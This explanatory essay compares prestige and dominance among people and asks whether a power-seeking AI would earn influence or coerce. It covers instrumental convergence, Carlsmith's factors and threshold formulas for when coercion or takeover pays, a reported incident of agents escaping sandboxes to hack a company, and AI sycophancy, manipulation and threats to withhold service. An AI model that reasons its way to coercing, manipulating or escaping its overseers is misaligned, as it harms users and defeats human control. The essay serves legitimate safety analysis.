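# Whether AI that wants power as a means would earn influence or take it by coercion

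## Prestige, dominance and power wanted as a means

Researchers who study status among people distinguish two ways of holding rank in a group. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because someone has knowledge, skill or other benefits to offer. Dominance is rank that someone holds by force, threat or intimidation, and others yield to it to avoid harm. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people now take advice from AI systems, hand them work and act on the results, and some researchers expect later systems to seek power of their own. An AI with no interest in status might still want power as a means to something else. Would such a system earn its influence or take it by coercion?

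Little has been published directly on whether AI that wants power as a means would earn influence or take it by coercion. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied prestige and dominance in people, and AI safety researchers have studied why a machine might seek power. Answering the question requires combining the two literatures, and most of the connections between them are inferences.

### Two kinds of rank

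A woman who can repair boilers has prestige on her street. Her neighbours ring her before they ring a plumber, take her word on whether a part will last another winter, and invite her to things, all without being made to. A boy has dominance if he gets the back seat of the school bus every morning by threatening whoever sits there. The other children move even if they think he has no right to the seat.

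The neighbours show deference, meaning that they act on someone else's judgement instead of their own. (According to one theory of why prestige evolved, learners offer goodwill in return for staying near someone worth learning from.) The children on the bus keep their own view of who should sit where, but act against it because acting on it would hurt. The difference shows when the powerful party is absent. A neighbour still follows the advice about the boiler when she is alone in her cellar, but the children take the back seat whenever the boy is ill.

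Neither definition includes a motive, and the boiler repairer's neighbours may defer to her just as much whatever her motive is. She may enjoy their admiration, in which case she has a drive for status and wants rank for its own sake. Or she may not care what they think of her, and keep up good relations only so that someone will mind her children. Her motive is then instrumental, meaning that she wants her standing only as a means to a further goal.

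An AI may have prestige-like influence, which it gains because people find it useful, trust it and defer to it, whether or not it wants status. Here, an AI "wants" a result if it tends to choose actions that bring that result about. The word implies nothing about feelings.

### Why power could serve almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) describes and doubts a narrow form of this thesis, that an AI system will develop an instinct for self-preservation whatever its goal. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Even if a robot doesn't value its own existence, it has a reason to avoid being switched off if it chooses its actions by whether coffee arrives,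 because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off.

The same reasoning covers money, computing power, access to other people's accounts and permission to act without supervision. A little notation shows why the final goal hardly matters. Let S be the set of outcomes an agent can bring about now, and let V(S) be the value, measured by the agent's own goal, of the best outcome in S. Gaining power means moving to a larger set S′ that contains everything in S and some further outcomes. Then

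V(S′) ≥ V(S)

for any goal at all, since the best item in a larger collection cannot be worse than the best item in a smaller collection inside it. A charity, a chess program and a thief could all use more options.

The sign is "greater than or equal to" because more power does not always help an agent. A robot told to bring one cup from the next room, for example, gains nothing from controlling the national grid. Power is most useful to an agent whose goal is open-ended, runs over a long time, or depends on things that other people control. The inequality also leaves out an important factor, which is what the agent must give up to get from S to S′.

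### The argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against fears of machine takeover in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a well-known article published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people expect intelligence to come with a drive to dominate because the two happened to go together in human history, when intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance and reproduce. In their view, intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and it does not by itself create a wish to dominate. The goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built the pursuit of survival into even simple nervous systems. AI systems never went through that process, so LeCun and Zador concluded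 that they have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. From such cases LeCun and Zador inferred that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. The elephants are the better example, since males and females of the same species are presumably about equally clever yet behave so differently. LeCun and Zador still expected people to use AI as a weapon and expected AI to disrupt the economy. They dismissed only a takeover that nobody had intended.

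Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, directly challenges one premise by arguing that natural selection already acts on AI. As Boudry recounts the argument, selection needs only variation, inheritance and traits that affect survival. AI models meet these conditions because they vary, new versions descend from old ones, and the less successful ones disappear from the market. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to push people to hand decisions to AI agents, and to favour agents that are deceptive and seek power.

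Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, accept that the three conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, while selection by a breeder produces what the breeder wants. Dogs also meet all three conditions, and most breeds are friendly because people did not let dogs that bit reproduce. AI developers and their customers likewise want cooperative systems, and companies hurry to correct chatbots that behave dangerously. Boudry does concede to Hendrycks that AIs competing in a truly Darwinian setting, with no one choosing among them, might well evolve a lust for dominance.

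The comparison with dogs is more persuasive about appetites than about conduct. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that a human breeder can act only on "external and visible characters", and developers likewise select on the behaviour they can observe. That selection would quickly remove open aggression, but it would do much less against a system that cooperated only as long as cooperation served its goals. If breeding for usefulness works as Boudry hopes, it produces systems that people like and rely on, which is a basis for prestige-like influence. Boudry does not discuss that consequence.

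LeCun has repeated the 2019 argument for years. In a social-media post that the technology news site The Decoder reported while he was at Meta, he wrote that the debate over existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance, and that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. His most recent plain statement of the argument seems to date from December 2025, when he said in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." The Decoder quotes this in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

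In his public remarks in October 2026, LeCun gave other reasons. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In one, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many fields.

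These reassurances are weaker than the old argument about drives, because they last only until AI is smart enough. The argument about drives, if it is right, holds however clever the machines become. In Seoul, LeCun also made an exception for mathematics and software development, where he allowed that AI does more than replay what people already know. This exception is large because AI agents act through software.

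### The reply, and what it leaves open

The standard reply to LeCun and Zador accepts almost everything they wrote about drives. Their Scientific American article says that intelligence supplies "merely the means" to a goal, and the reply adds that control over other people can be one of those means. For example, a water company that wants a valley for a reservoir needs the villagers gone, although nobody on its board wants to rule them and the board may feel some sympathy for them.

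LeCun's account of the July incident fits this pattern fairly well. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. If so, systems with no drive to dominate broke into another company's computers while carrying out a task. Better sandboxes might have stopped them, as LeCun believes, but relying on containment means accepting that the absence of such a drive was not enough to prevent the break-in.

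So an AI without a drive to dominate isn't necessarily safe, but it won't necessarily try to take control either. For the reply to show that it would, several more things must be true. The system must pursue goals over some stretch of time, though Boudry suspects that all such talk of AI "goals" is misleading. Its goals must conflict with what people would allow, though LeCun expects people to keep setting those goals. Control must also be worth the effort and risk of getting it. The disagreement is mainly about these conditions, and the points about elephants and testosterone have little bearing on them.

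Cost is where the reply runs out. To the inequality above, add a term c for everything the agent gives up or risks on the way to greater power: effort, delay, the chance that someone notices and shuts it down. Seeking power makes sense for the agent only if

V(S′) − V(S) > c,

and c depends on the method. The water company can buy the houses at a generous price or ask a court to evict the owners. Its reason for wanting the valley is the same in both cases and tells an observer nothing about which it will do. Likewise, instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to want control of a budget, a laboratory or a power station. It does not settle whether the AI would get that control by threatening the people in charge or by doing such good work that they hand it over.

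Much of the popular argument has skipped this step. The Scientific American article used as examples HAL, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew, and Skynet, the defence system that starts a nuclear war. Both are stories of dominance, and they could easily leave a reader thinking that an AI either seizes power by force or has none. A system that wants power purely as a means has no pride to satisfy by winning a fight, and would have no reason to prefer being feared to being trusted unless fear worked better. It would have no attachment to earning trust either, and could stop doing so once that stopped working. It might also use manipulation, which can look just like prestige from the outside when it succeeds, but which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, without force or real merit.

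### Three questions

One of the subject's three questions is whether an AI that wants power as a means would choose to earn influence or to coerce people. The answer depends on conditions that make earning influence easier or harder than coercion, such as how strong the system is and how easily people could do without it. Evidence about what AI models do when a person stands between them and a goal also bears on the answer.

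Another question is whether useful systems gain power even if they do not seek it. LeCun's own picture of the future makes this hard to dismiss. In February 2026 he said that every one of us will manage a staff of intelligent machines, which may be smarter than us and will do our bidding, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). He compared this to the way politicians and professors gain by surrounding themselves with people cleverer than they are, and added that it is really the graduate students who teach the professor. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he insisted that "we will still be their boss" and will tell the machines what to work on, but a little later he remarked that good students "redirect things a bit".

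LeCun compares AI to staff who know more than the person they work for, and offers this as a reason not to fear dominance. The comparison works tolerably well for that purpose, but it also describes prestige-like influence on a very large scale. A minister whose advisers know far more than she does still signs the papers, but she may decide little of what is in them, even if no adviser wants her job.

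Power that an AI gains in this way may not be benign, although free consent counts in its favour and most people would rather live among skilled neighbours than among bullies. When the interviewer in the Digital Watch transcript asked whether students would become dependent on AI, LeCun answered that of course we will be, as he is on his glasses. Dependence here means that it has become hard or impossible to stop relying on a system. Glasses are a reassuring example because they correct the wearer's sight without helping to choose where the wearer goes. An AI adviser does help with such choices, and people who depend on it may find it hard to tell when its advice has stopped serving them, or to stop using it once they can tell.

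## How prestige and dominance work among people and what carries over to AI

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that learners offer goodwill to stay near someone worth learning from. They called this the information-goods theory because the good the prestigious person supplies is knowledge.

The theory starts from differences in skill. In any group a few people hunt, heal or argue better than the rest, and a learner who copies the best of them does better than one who copies at random. Natural selection would therefore favour learners who could rank the people around them. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) explains that this ranking leads everyone to want to learn from the same few people, so learners have to compete for their company. They offer deference, which in this theory also covers favours. They help the expert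 build a canoe, give way in conversation, praise the expert in public and bring gifts. In return, the expert lets them stay close enough to watch.

Other people can see this courting, so a newcomer who can't yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one can start by learning from the hunters others watch and flatter. Deference then serves as evidence of skill, and a person's prestige can stop matching the skill that first earned it.

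Learners also copy more than they need. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl studying the best hunter in her community. He sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots and adds a third feather to his arrows. She can't tell which of these habits make him successful, so she copies most of them. The same tendency may explain why people ask skilled athletes for advice on matters unrelated to sport.

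### Following the most popular person

If the theory is right, people should use popularity as a stand-in for skill only when they can't see skill directly. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested this with an online quiz taken by 269 people in 30 groups of up to ten. The quiz had 100 two-choice questions on geography, art, languages and weights. On each question, players could either answer or copy someone else in their group.

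For the first 40 questions, players in 20 of the groups could see one another's scores when they chose whom to copy. Players in the ten control groups saw only random ID numbers. For the last 60 questions, players who wanted to copy someone had to choose which of two kinds of information to see. In every group, one option was how many times others had copied each player during the first 40 questions. The other option was the players' scores in half of the 20 groups that had seen scores earlier, and ID numbers in all the remaining groups.

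Players chose the copy count when they could not see the scores themselves and the count came from people who had seen them. When the scores were available, players preferred those. In the control groups, where the copy count was worthless, Brand and colleagues found no clear preference for it, though their estimate leaned towards one. Players who had seen the scores in the first round and later looked at the copy count picked the most-copied person available about 98% of the time.

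Average scores were 69.7% and 69.5% in the two sets of groups with useful information and 66.9% in the control groups, but the difference was not reliable. One reason may be that most players copied on fewer than ten questions. The three best players in the experiment were all in control groups. Nobody there could see how good they were, so their skill earned them little prestige, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

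In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how unequal influence becomes when people must copy someone. They put 800 online recruits into groups of ten and showed them 80 blue and yellow dots for one second. Each person guessed which colour was more common, then had to adopt another member's guess. A table listed how often others had copied each member and how accurate that member had been over the last one, three, five or ten rounds, depending on the group.

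Let P be the number of times others have copied a person. In the analysis, the pull of that person's popularity is proportional to

P^s,

where s is the group's sensitivity to prestige. At s = 0 nobody cares about popularity. At s = 1, someone with twice as many copiers pulls twice as hard. Morgan and colleagues estimated s at 2.76, which makes the pull nearly seven times as strong. Influence in the groups had an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has equal influence and 1 means that one person has all of it. In a companion simulation of 400 people, with no differences in skill and no barriers of distance, the whole population followed one person once s reached 1.5.

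The quality of the leaders depended on what people could see. Members who saw only the latest round gave popularity more than three times the weight of accuracy, and several unskilled people gained large followings. Members who saw ten rounds gave popularity less than half the weight of accuracy. Influence was just as unequal in those groups, but mainly because people copied the most accurate member. Robin Watson, one of the researchers, told ASU News, in *From leadership to influencers* (2026), that this snowball effect "isn't necessarily a bad thing" if influential people have useful information. That condition can fail, as it did in the groups that saw only the latest round. Because the experiment forced everyone to copy, it is better evidence of whom people follow than of how much they follow.

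### Why the weaker party yields

A dominant person doesn't need a skill worth learning, but others must have a reason to give way. Biologists explain that reason with the hawk-dove game. Two animals want the same resource, which is worth R. A hawk fights for all of it, while a dove shares with another dove and backs away from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by L. The table gives the average payoff to an animal using the strategy in each row, with the result for R = 4 and L = 10 in brackets.

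| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Play hawk | (R − L)/2 (−3) | R (4) |
| Play dove | 0 (0) | R/2 (2) |

A hawk does well among doves and badly among other hawks. When L is larger than R, the share of hawks in a population of animals with fixed habits settles at R/L, here 40%. Each animal then averages 1.2, compared with 2 if none of them fought.

Animals can do better if they share a signal for who should yield. *Dominance in humans* (Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) describes a rule called "bourgeois", under which an animal fights if it arrived first and yields if it arrived second. Two animals that follow this rule never fight each other, and their average score is 2. Against animals that follow it, a constant hawk averages 0.5 and a constant dove averages 1, so the rule drives out both. Order of arrival is an arbitrary signal, and size, age or the result of an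 earlier fight can work equally well. When animals use strength or past fights to decide who yields, they form a dominance hierarchy.

Yielding is usually sensible for the weaker animal. If its chance of winning is q, then fighting an opponent that is sure to fight back pays

qR − (1 − q)L,

and yielding pays nothing. With the numbers above, fighting is better only if q is greater than about 71%. This is why threats can replace most of the violence. The boy on the school bus may keep the back seat for a year after winning one fight.

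### How the two routes compare in groups

Some researchers doubt that adults can gain rank by intimidation, since groups could ignore or expel a bully. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) put 191 students into 36 single-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member of a high-scoring group would receive $5. Afterwards the students rated how much they feared and admired one another.

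The ratings of dominance and prestige were almost completely unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.01. Both went with influence, as these correlations show:

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence in the eyes of group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence in the eyes of outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's final ranking to the person's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
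| Liking by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |

The third row matters most because it reflects what the groups decided, not anyone's impression of who led. The two routes did equally well on that measure, but neither did very well. The students also had little to fear from one another. Their average dominance rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the experiment is better evidence about pushiness than about serious threats.

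Twenty minutes may also be too short for a group to discover how little a dominant member knows. *On the dynamics of social hierarchy* (Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) followed 263 students in 66 project groups through a 16-week semester. The project counted for 30% of their grade, and they rated their teammates four times. In the second week, both prestige and dominance were associated with higher rank. From then on, prestige raised a student's later rank, and higher rank raised later prestige even more. The study found no substantial later effect of dominance, but the paper calls that result inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.12 and a range of plausible values from −0.09 to 0.38. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) states more strongly that the dominant students' advantage had declined sharply and even ceased by the fourth week.

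Dominance lasted longer in another study that Chen Zeng and colleagues review, which followed more than 350 business students in teams of five or six for a month. Students whose teammates rated them as dominant at the start gained influence as the project went on. Chen Zeng and colleagues note that dominance has stronger effects where norms of equality are weak, which could explain the difference. The study's length could also explain it, since a month is much shorter than a semester.

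### Wanting to be feared and wanting to be liked

Psychologists also study why people seek rank. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* treats dominance and prestige as two separate ways of seeking status. According to *Dominant Leaders are Bad for Groups. Why Do They Succeed?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, people who rely on dominance crave power and tend to sort others into allies and foes. Such leaders often see talented group members as threats, and in one experiment they ostracised a talented member. People who rely on prestige share what they know, but they also have a stronger need for affiliation and fear that others will judge them badly.

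That fear can lead to bad decisions. According to Kellogg Insight's *Understanding your leadership style*, *To Lead or to Be Liked* (Case, Bae and Maner, 2018) found that prestige-oriented leaders went against what they thought best for the organisation when that choice would be unpopular and they had to make it in public. When their subordinates would not find out, they did what they thought best. Leaders who depend on goodwill may therefore serve their followers worse when their followers can see their decisions.

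### What restrains dominance

Human bullies face more obstacles than the strongest chimpanzee in a troop does. Chen Zeng and colleagues first point out that subordinates are valuable to the people above them. A subordinate who hunts, shares food or helps in war can threaten to stop, or can leave. An outside option is what a person can fall back on after leaving a relationship, and it limits what the other side can demand. Among mobile hunter-gatherers, marriages, gifts and shared rituals linked separate bands, so people who left one band often had somewhere else to go.

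Those who stay can band together against the bully. Language lets them plan in secret, and poisoned arrows and ambushes let weak people kill a strong one at little risk. In the hawk-dove game, a coalition makes the bully less likely to win and makes losing more harmful. Social norms often stop a bully before the group resorts to killing. Hunter-gatherer communities respond to attempts at domination with criticism and ridicule, then ostracism, and in extreme cases execution.

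Dominant people try to weaken these restraints. Cheng writes that they restrict the flow of information, undermine social cohesion and set their allies on dissenters. People also sometimes want a dominant leader, and according to *Rebels with a cause?*, this preference grows during economic uncertainty and competition between groups.

Prestige meets much less resistance. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, found that dominant leaders provoked collective moral opposition among their followers and that prestige-based leaders did not. Some societies do hold prestige in check. Morgan and colleagues mention that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa insult the meat a successful hunter brings home, and that Aché hunters in South America leave their kills outside the camp for others to find. But Cheng argues that such levelling mostly protects people from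 unequal shares and from undeserved recognition, and leaves real skill alone. (The economist Robin Hanson objects that groups enforce prestige too.)

### How prestige becomes a means of coercion

One person can combine the two routes. The "Big Men" of Melanesia held no office and usually led no more than about 80 people. Henrich and colleagues describe how such a man first attracted followers by his skill in gardening, oratory, war or magic. He organised their work and gave away what it produced, which put others in his debt and brought in more followers. Eventually people followed him for different reasons. Those closest to him wanted to learn from him, those further out valued what he could organise, and those on the edge obeyed because he now had enough followers to threaten them.

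In larger societies, prestige can bring wealth and office, and with them control over other people's rewards and punishments. Chen Zeng and colleagues also suggest that someone who supplies a benefit can gain power without followers or office by threatening to withhold it. The threat grows stronger as others need the benefit more. This may be why, in one sample they cite, dominant people tried to please others as well as coerce them, while prestigious people only tried to please. The psychologist Patricia Hawley found that the children and adolescents who were best at controlling resources combined pleasing with coercion.

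### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments included an AI, so applying their findings to AI means reasoning from the mechanisms. The first step of the information-goods theory carries over most easily, because AI systems know things that their users don't and people seek them out for that reason. In a 2023 article, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines transmit or generate, and counted chatbots among the models that people learn from. Other researchers have begun to measure how far people defer to chatbots.

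People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't check the answer, much like Morgan's groups with poor information. They may choose a system because their colleagues use it, and their colleagues may have chosen it for the same reason. Published test results could help, much as the scores did in Brand's quiz, if the tests resemble what people ask. Trust might also spread from one subject to another, so that users listen to a system's advice about their marriage because it writes good computer code. People can resist this when they have better evidence. Brand and colleagues report that, in a related study of volunteer groups in Cornwall, members chose the person with the highest quiz score to answer a bonus round for them, rather than the person with the most prestige in the group.

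The step in which learners offer gifts and praise in exchange for access fits AI badly. A master hunter can teach only a few people at a time, so learners compete for his attention. A chatbot can serve millions of people at once, so users may pay the company, but they don't need to give the chatbot gifts or praise its character.

Henrich and Gil-White wrote of learners who "sycophantically ingratiate themselves" with experts, but an AI may flatter the people who learn from it. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. An AI that wanted power only as a means would not share the fear of disapproval that drives some prestige-oriented leaders, but it could still tell users what they wanted to hear if that kept them coming back. A model could also learn to do this without wanting power, if its training rewarded answers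 that users liked.

In Morgan's simulation, distance kept a single person from leading everyone, but it does little to limit the influence of a chatbot that serves millions of people. Competition between chatbots could limit how far one source's influence spreads, though less so if the competitors give similar advice. Followers may also learn less from a chatbot. The girl who copies the hunter may become a hunter herself and stop needing him, whereas someone who copies a chatbot's answer may learn nothing about how to find the next one.

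Dominance carries over only if the AI has something to threaten people with. A system that can only write text has fairly little, while one that handles a company's payments or an employee's private messages has more, and it probably got that access by being useful. The hawk-dove game also changes for software that can run as many copies at once. If other copies would go on pursuing the same goal, an AI might lose little when someone shut down one of them, so it would risk less in a fight than an animal would. But a developer who caught one copy making threats could retrain or withdraw them all, and the AI would then lose a great deal.

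Some restraints on human dominance carry over to AI better than others. Outside options still limit an AI's power as long as people can use another system, ask a human expert or do the job themselves. Ridicule and ostracism would matter to an AI without a drive for status only if it lost users or access as a result. Switching the system off takes the place of weapons such as poisoned arrows, but people can do it only if they control the computers it runs on. People can still form coalitions, but if they relied on AI systems to write and summarise their messages, a hostile system could restrict information and divide its opponents more easily than a human bully could.

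A Big Man's route from prestige to force fits AI less well, because he needed followers who would threaten others for him. Most users of a chatbot have never met one another and would be unlikely to fight for it. But an AI could coerce people without loyal followers by threatening to withhold its service, if they would suffer without it. The system could stay polite and useful until it made a demand. The followers in Ronay's research united against leaders they recognised as dominant, and users would have little reason to see the system that way before the demand.

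## When earning influence pays better than coercion

In the hawk-dove game, an animal that backs away from a fight gets nothing, but an AI that doesn't threaten people may still gain a lot, because useful systems tend to receive computing power, access and permission to keep working. If it wants power only as a means, it has reason to threaten people only when threats would serve its goals better than staying useful would.

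The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the parts of such a decision in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He asked when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in harmful ways that its developers did not intend, such as threatening people or hacking a payment system. He did not write about prestige and dominance.

### Four factors in the decision

Carlsmith first sets aside systems that could not choose between earning influence and coercion. To make that choice, an AI has to plan, care about results in the world, and care about them long enough to use the power it gains. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stolen computing power but may not have time to steal it.

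For the remaining systems, Carlsmith compares the best option that stays within the rules with the best option that breaks them. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Four things matter to her choice:

- **Satisfaction** is how much she likes the permitted option, which is to carry on with her job at her present salary.
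- **Ambition** is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would have to spend it abroad under a false name.
- **Inhibition** is how much she minds the lying and stealing along the way.
- **Failure aversion** is how much she wants to avoid the outcomes in which the theft fails, especially the ones in which the police catch her.

An AI's satisfaction would depend on how well its goals are met while it keeps serving people. Failure might mean its developers retrain it or shut it down. Carlsmith thinks many arguments about AI risk, including some of his own earlier ones, moved too quickly from "power would be useful to this system" to "this system will seize power". The usefulness of power mainly affects ambition, and the other three factors can outweigh it.

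### A threshold for coercion

Carlsmith gives no formula, and he does not assume that an AI strictly maximises expected value. But a simple formula can illustrate how his factors work against one another. Suppose an AI must choose once between serving people and coercing them, and let

- S be the value of continued service,
- V be the value of successful coercion,
- K be the cost of the attempt, including effort and any aversion to making threats,
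- L be the extra loss if the attempt fails, and
- p be the chance that it succeeds.

The AI's own goals set all these values. (S is a number here, not the set of outcomes in the earlier inequality about power.) The AI pays K whether or not it succeeds, so coercion is worth

pV − (1 − p)L − K

on average. This is more than S when

p > (S + K + L)/(V + L).

The table works this out in arbitrary units.

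| Case | S | K | L | V | Coercion pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service is worth little | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Service is worth more | 60 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Service is worth little and failure is costly | 20 | 10 | 20 | 100 | about 0.42 |

An AI with a 50% chance of success would therefore use coercion in the first and third cases and keep serving in the second. The hawk-dove calculation is a special case of the same formula. If yielding has a value of zero and the attempt itself causes no loss, a prize of 4 and an injury of 10 give the earlier threshold of about 71%.

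Better service and harsher penalties both raise the threshold, but only better service can raise it above 1, where no chance of success is high enough to make coercion worthwhile. In the first case, the threshold is 1.05 if S is 95. Penalties alone cannot raise it that far because they matter only when the attempt fails. Even if L is 900, the threshold in the first case is only 0.93. Carlsmith urges great care, on ethical and practical grounds, about making failure worse for an AI. He is more open to making the permitted option better, and adds that people may have moral reasons to do so.

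The formula ignores the possibility that an AI may be able to wait, in which case part of the value of serving now could be the chance to seize power later from a stronger position. It also assumes that a large enough gain will always outweigh inhibition. Some people would refuse to threaten a child for any amount of money, and an AI with a rule that firm against coercion would have no threshold above which it would use it.

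### When success is nearly certain

As p approaches 1, the loss from failure stops mattering. Coercion then pays whenever

V − K > S.

In all three cases in the table, V − K is 90, so an AI certain of success would use coercion in every one.

Carlsmith thinks this explains why older writing on AI risk could say so little about incentives. Much of it assumed an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow world domination. If such a system could also take over easily and in many ways, it would hardly need to worry about failure. Its inhibitions would also restrain it less, because it could look for a route they did not cover. A system that minded lying, for example, might find a misleading statement that it did not define as a lie.

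Even a modest goal might lead to a takeover. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that is supposed to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to be more certain it has succeeded. Suppose this AI values ordinary service at 99, world control at 100 and a failed takeover at 0. It would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 99%. But if it were averse enough to the attempt itself to subtract 1 from either outcome, takeover would never be the better choice. A weak inhibition could therefore be enough if it covered every route to takeover. Carlsmith suspects that this may be less difficult in practice than it sounds, if developers could reliably instil a long list of inhibitions, including ones against manipulation, hacking and anything people would object to at the time.

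Having many routes to power also makes an AI's method harder to predict. An AI that could take over by threats might also be able to do so by persuasion, and in that case even a slight dislike of threats would lead it to choose persuasion. Near-certain success is a good reason to expect such an AI to take power, but a weaker reason to expect it to use coercion.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, since somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and people could use them to guard the new one. That protection would fail if the weaker AIs joined the new one.

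### What makes service worth more

Raising S would do the most to keep an AI earning its influence. S depends first on what the AI wants. Many people will be willing to give a laboratory to an AI that wants to cure a disease, but an AI whose goal people forbid will get little help with it, however good its work is.

S also depends on how long people will let the system continue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may switch it off or reprogram it. The company would have good reason to do so, because an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% is worth much less to it than one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that expected to be replaced would have little to gain from serving the company well. If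 S and L are both 0 in the first case in the table, the threshold falls to 0.1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that this leaves the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with further punishment would deter it very little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would do little to help, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable. Such a right also benefits the AI only by taking something from people.

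Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can. People might trade computing power to an AI for a cancer cure, for example, and both sides would gain. No court could enforce an AI's contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. But the prospect of many small deals could make peace worth more than victory, since an attack would end the trade.

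This proposal would raise S, but it could also raise p, because an AI can spend its money on ways to win a fight. Suppose property rights raise S from 20 to 60, which raises the threshold for attacking from 0.3 to 0.7, but the AI's new wealth raises p from 0.25 to 0.75. The AI would now attack, whereas it would have kept serving without the reform. The proposal works only if trade raises the value of peace faster than it raises the AI's chance of winning.

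Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein accept that an extremely powerful system might need nothing from humans, but they expect human work to keep its value for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain by paying them to do some of the work, since its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. This explains why trading with people could be better for the AI than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than taking their land and electricity, which might be worth more to the AI than their labour.

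Peace can also break down even when both sides would prefer it. Goldstein (2025) applied a bargaining model of war to humans and AI of broadly human capability, and pointed to information failures and commitment problems as possible causes. An information failure could arise if the two sides disagreed about p. With K at 10, L at 0 and V at 100, an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of success will attack unless service is worth at least 40. People who think its chance is 10% will see no need to offer anything, which could cause a fight that a better estimate would have prevented.

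### Would capable agents rely on dominance?

The researcher John Wentworth expects highly capable AI to make little use of dominance. In *Three Notions of "Power"* (2024), he describes three people who each had a different kind of power. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, yet he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power after Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, though he had commanded only 13 employees. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, had the power to get what he wanted. In 1774, the year the king of France died of smallpox, Jesty protected his wife and children from the disease by infecting them with cowpox.

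Wentworth sees dominance as a simple trick that evolution found for avoiding costly fights between animals of limited intelligence, which fits the hawk-dove game. He thinks people imagine an AI takeover as a display of dominance because humans crave dominance almost for its own sake. He expects more capable agents to rely mainly on bargaining and skill. Money can buy almost anything someone else knows how to supply, and skill is needed for the rest. Jesty could not have bought the cowpox treatment, because hardly anyone knew it worked and, in Wentworth's view, most buyers could not have told it from the many fakes.

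Wentworth also argues that dominance works badly in large groups. In a market, people learn from prices what others need and have a reason to supply it. In a hierarchy, decisions have to wait for the few people at the top, as they do in many large companies. An AI capable enough to keep track of everything itself, he adds, could do all the work and would not need subordinates.

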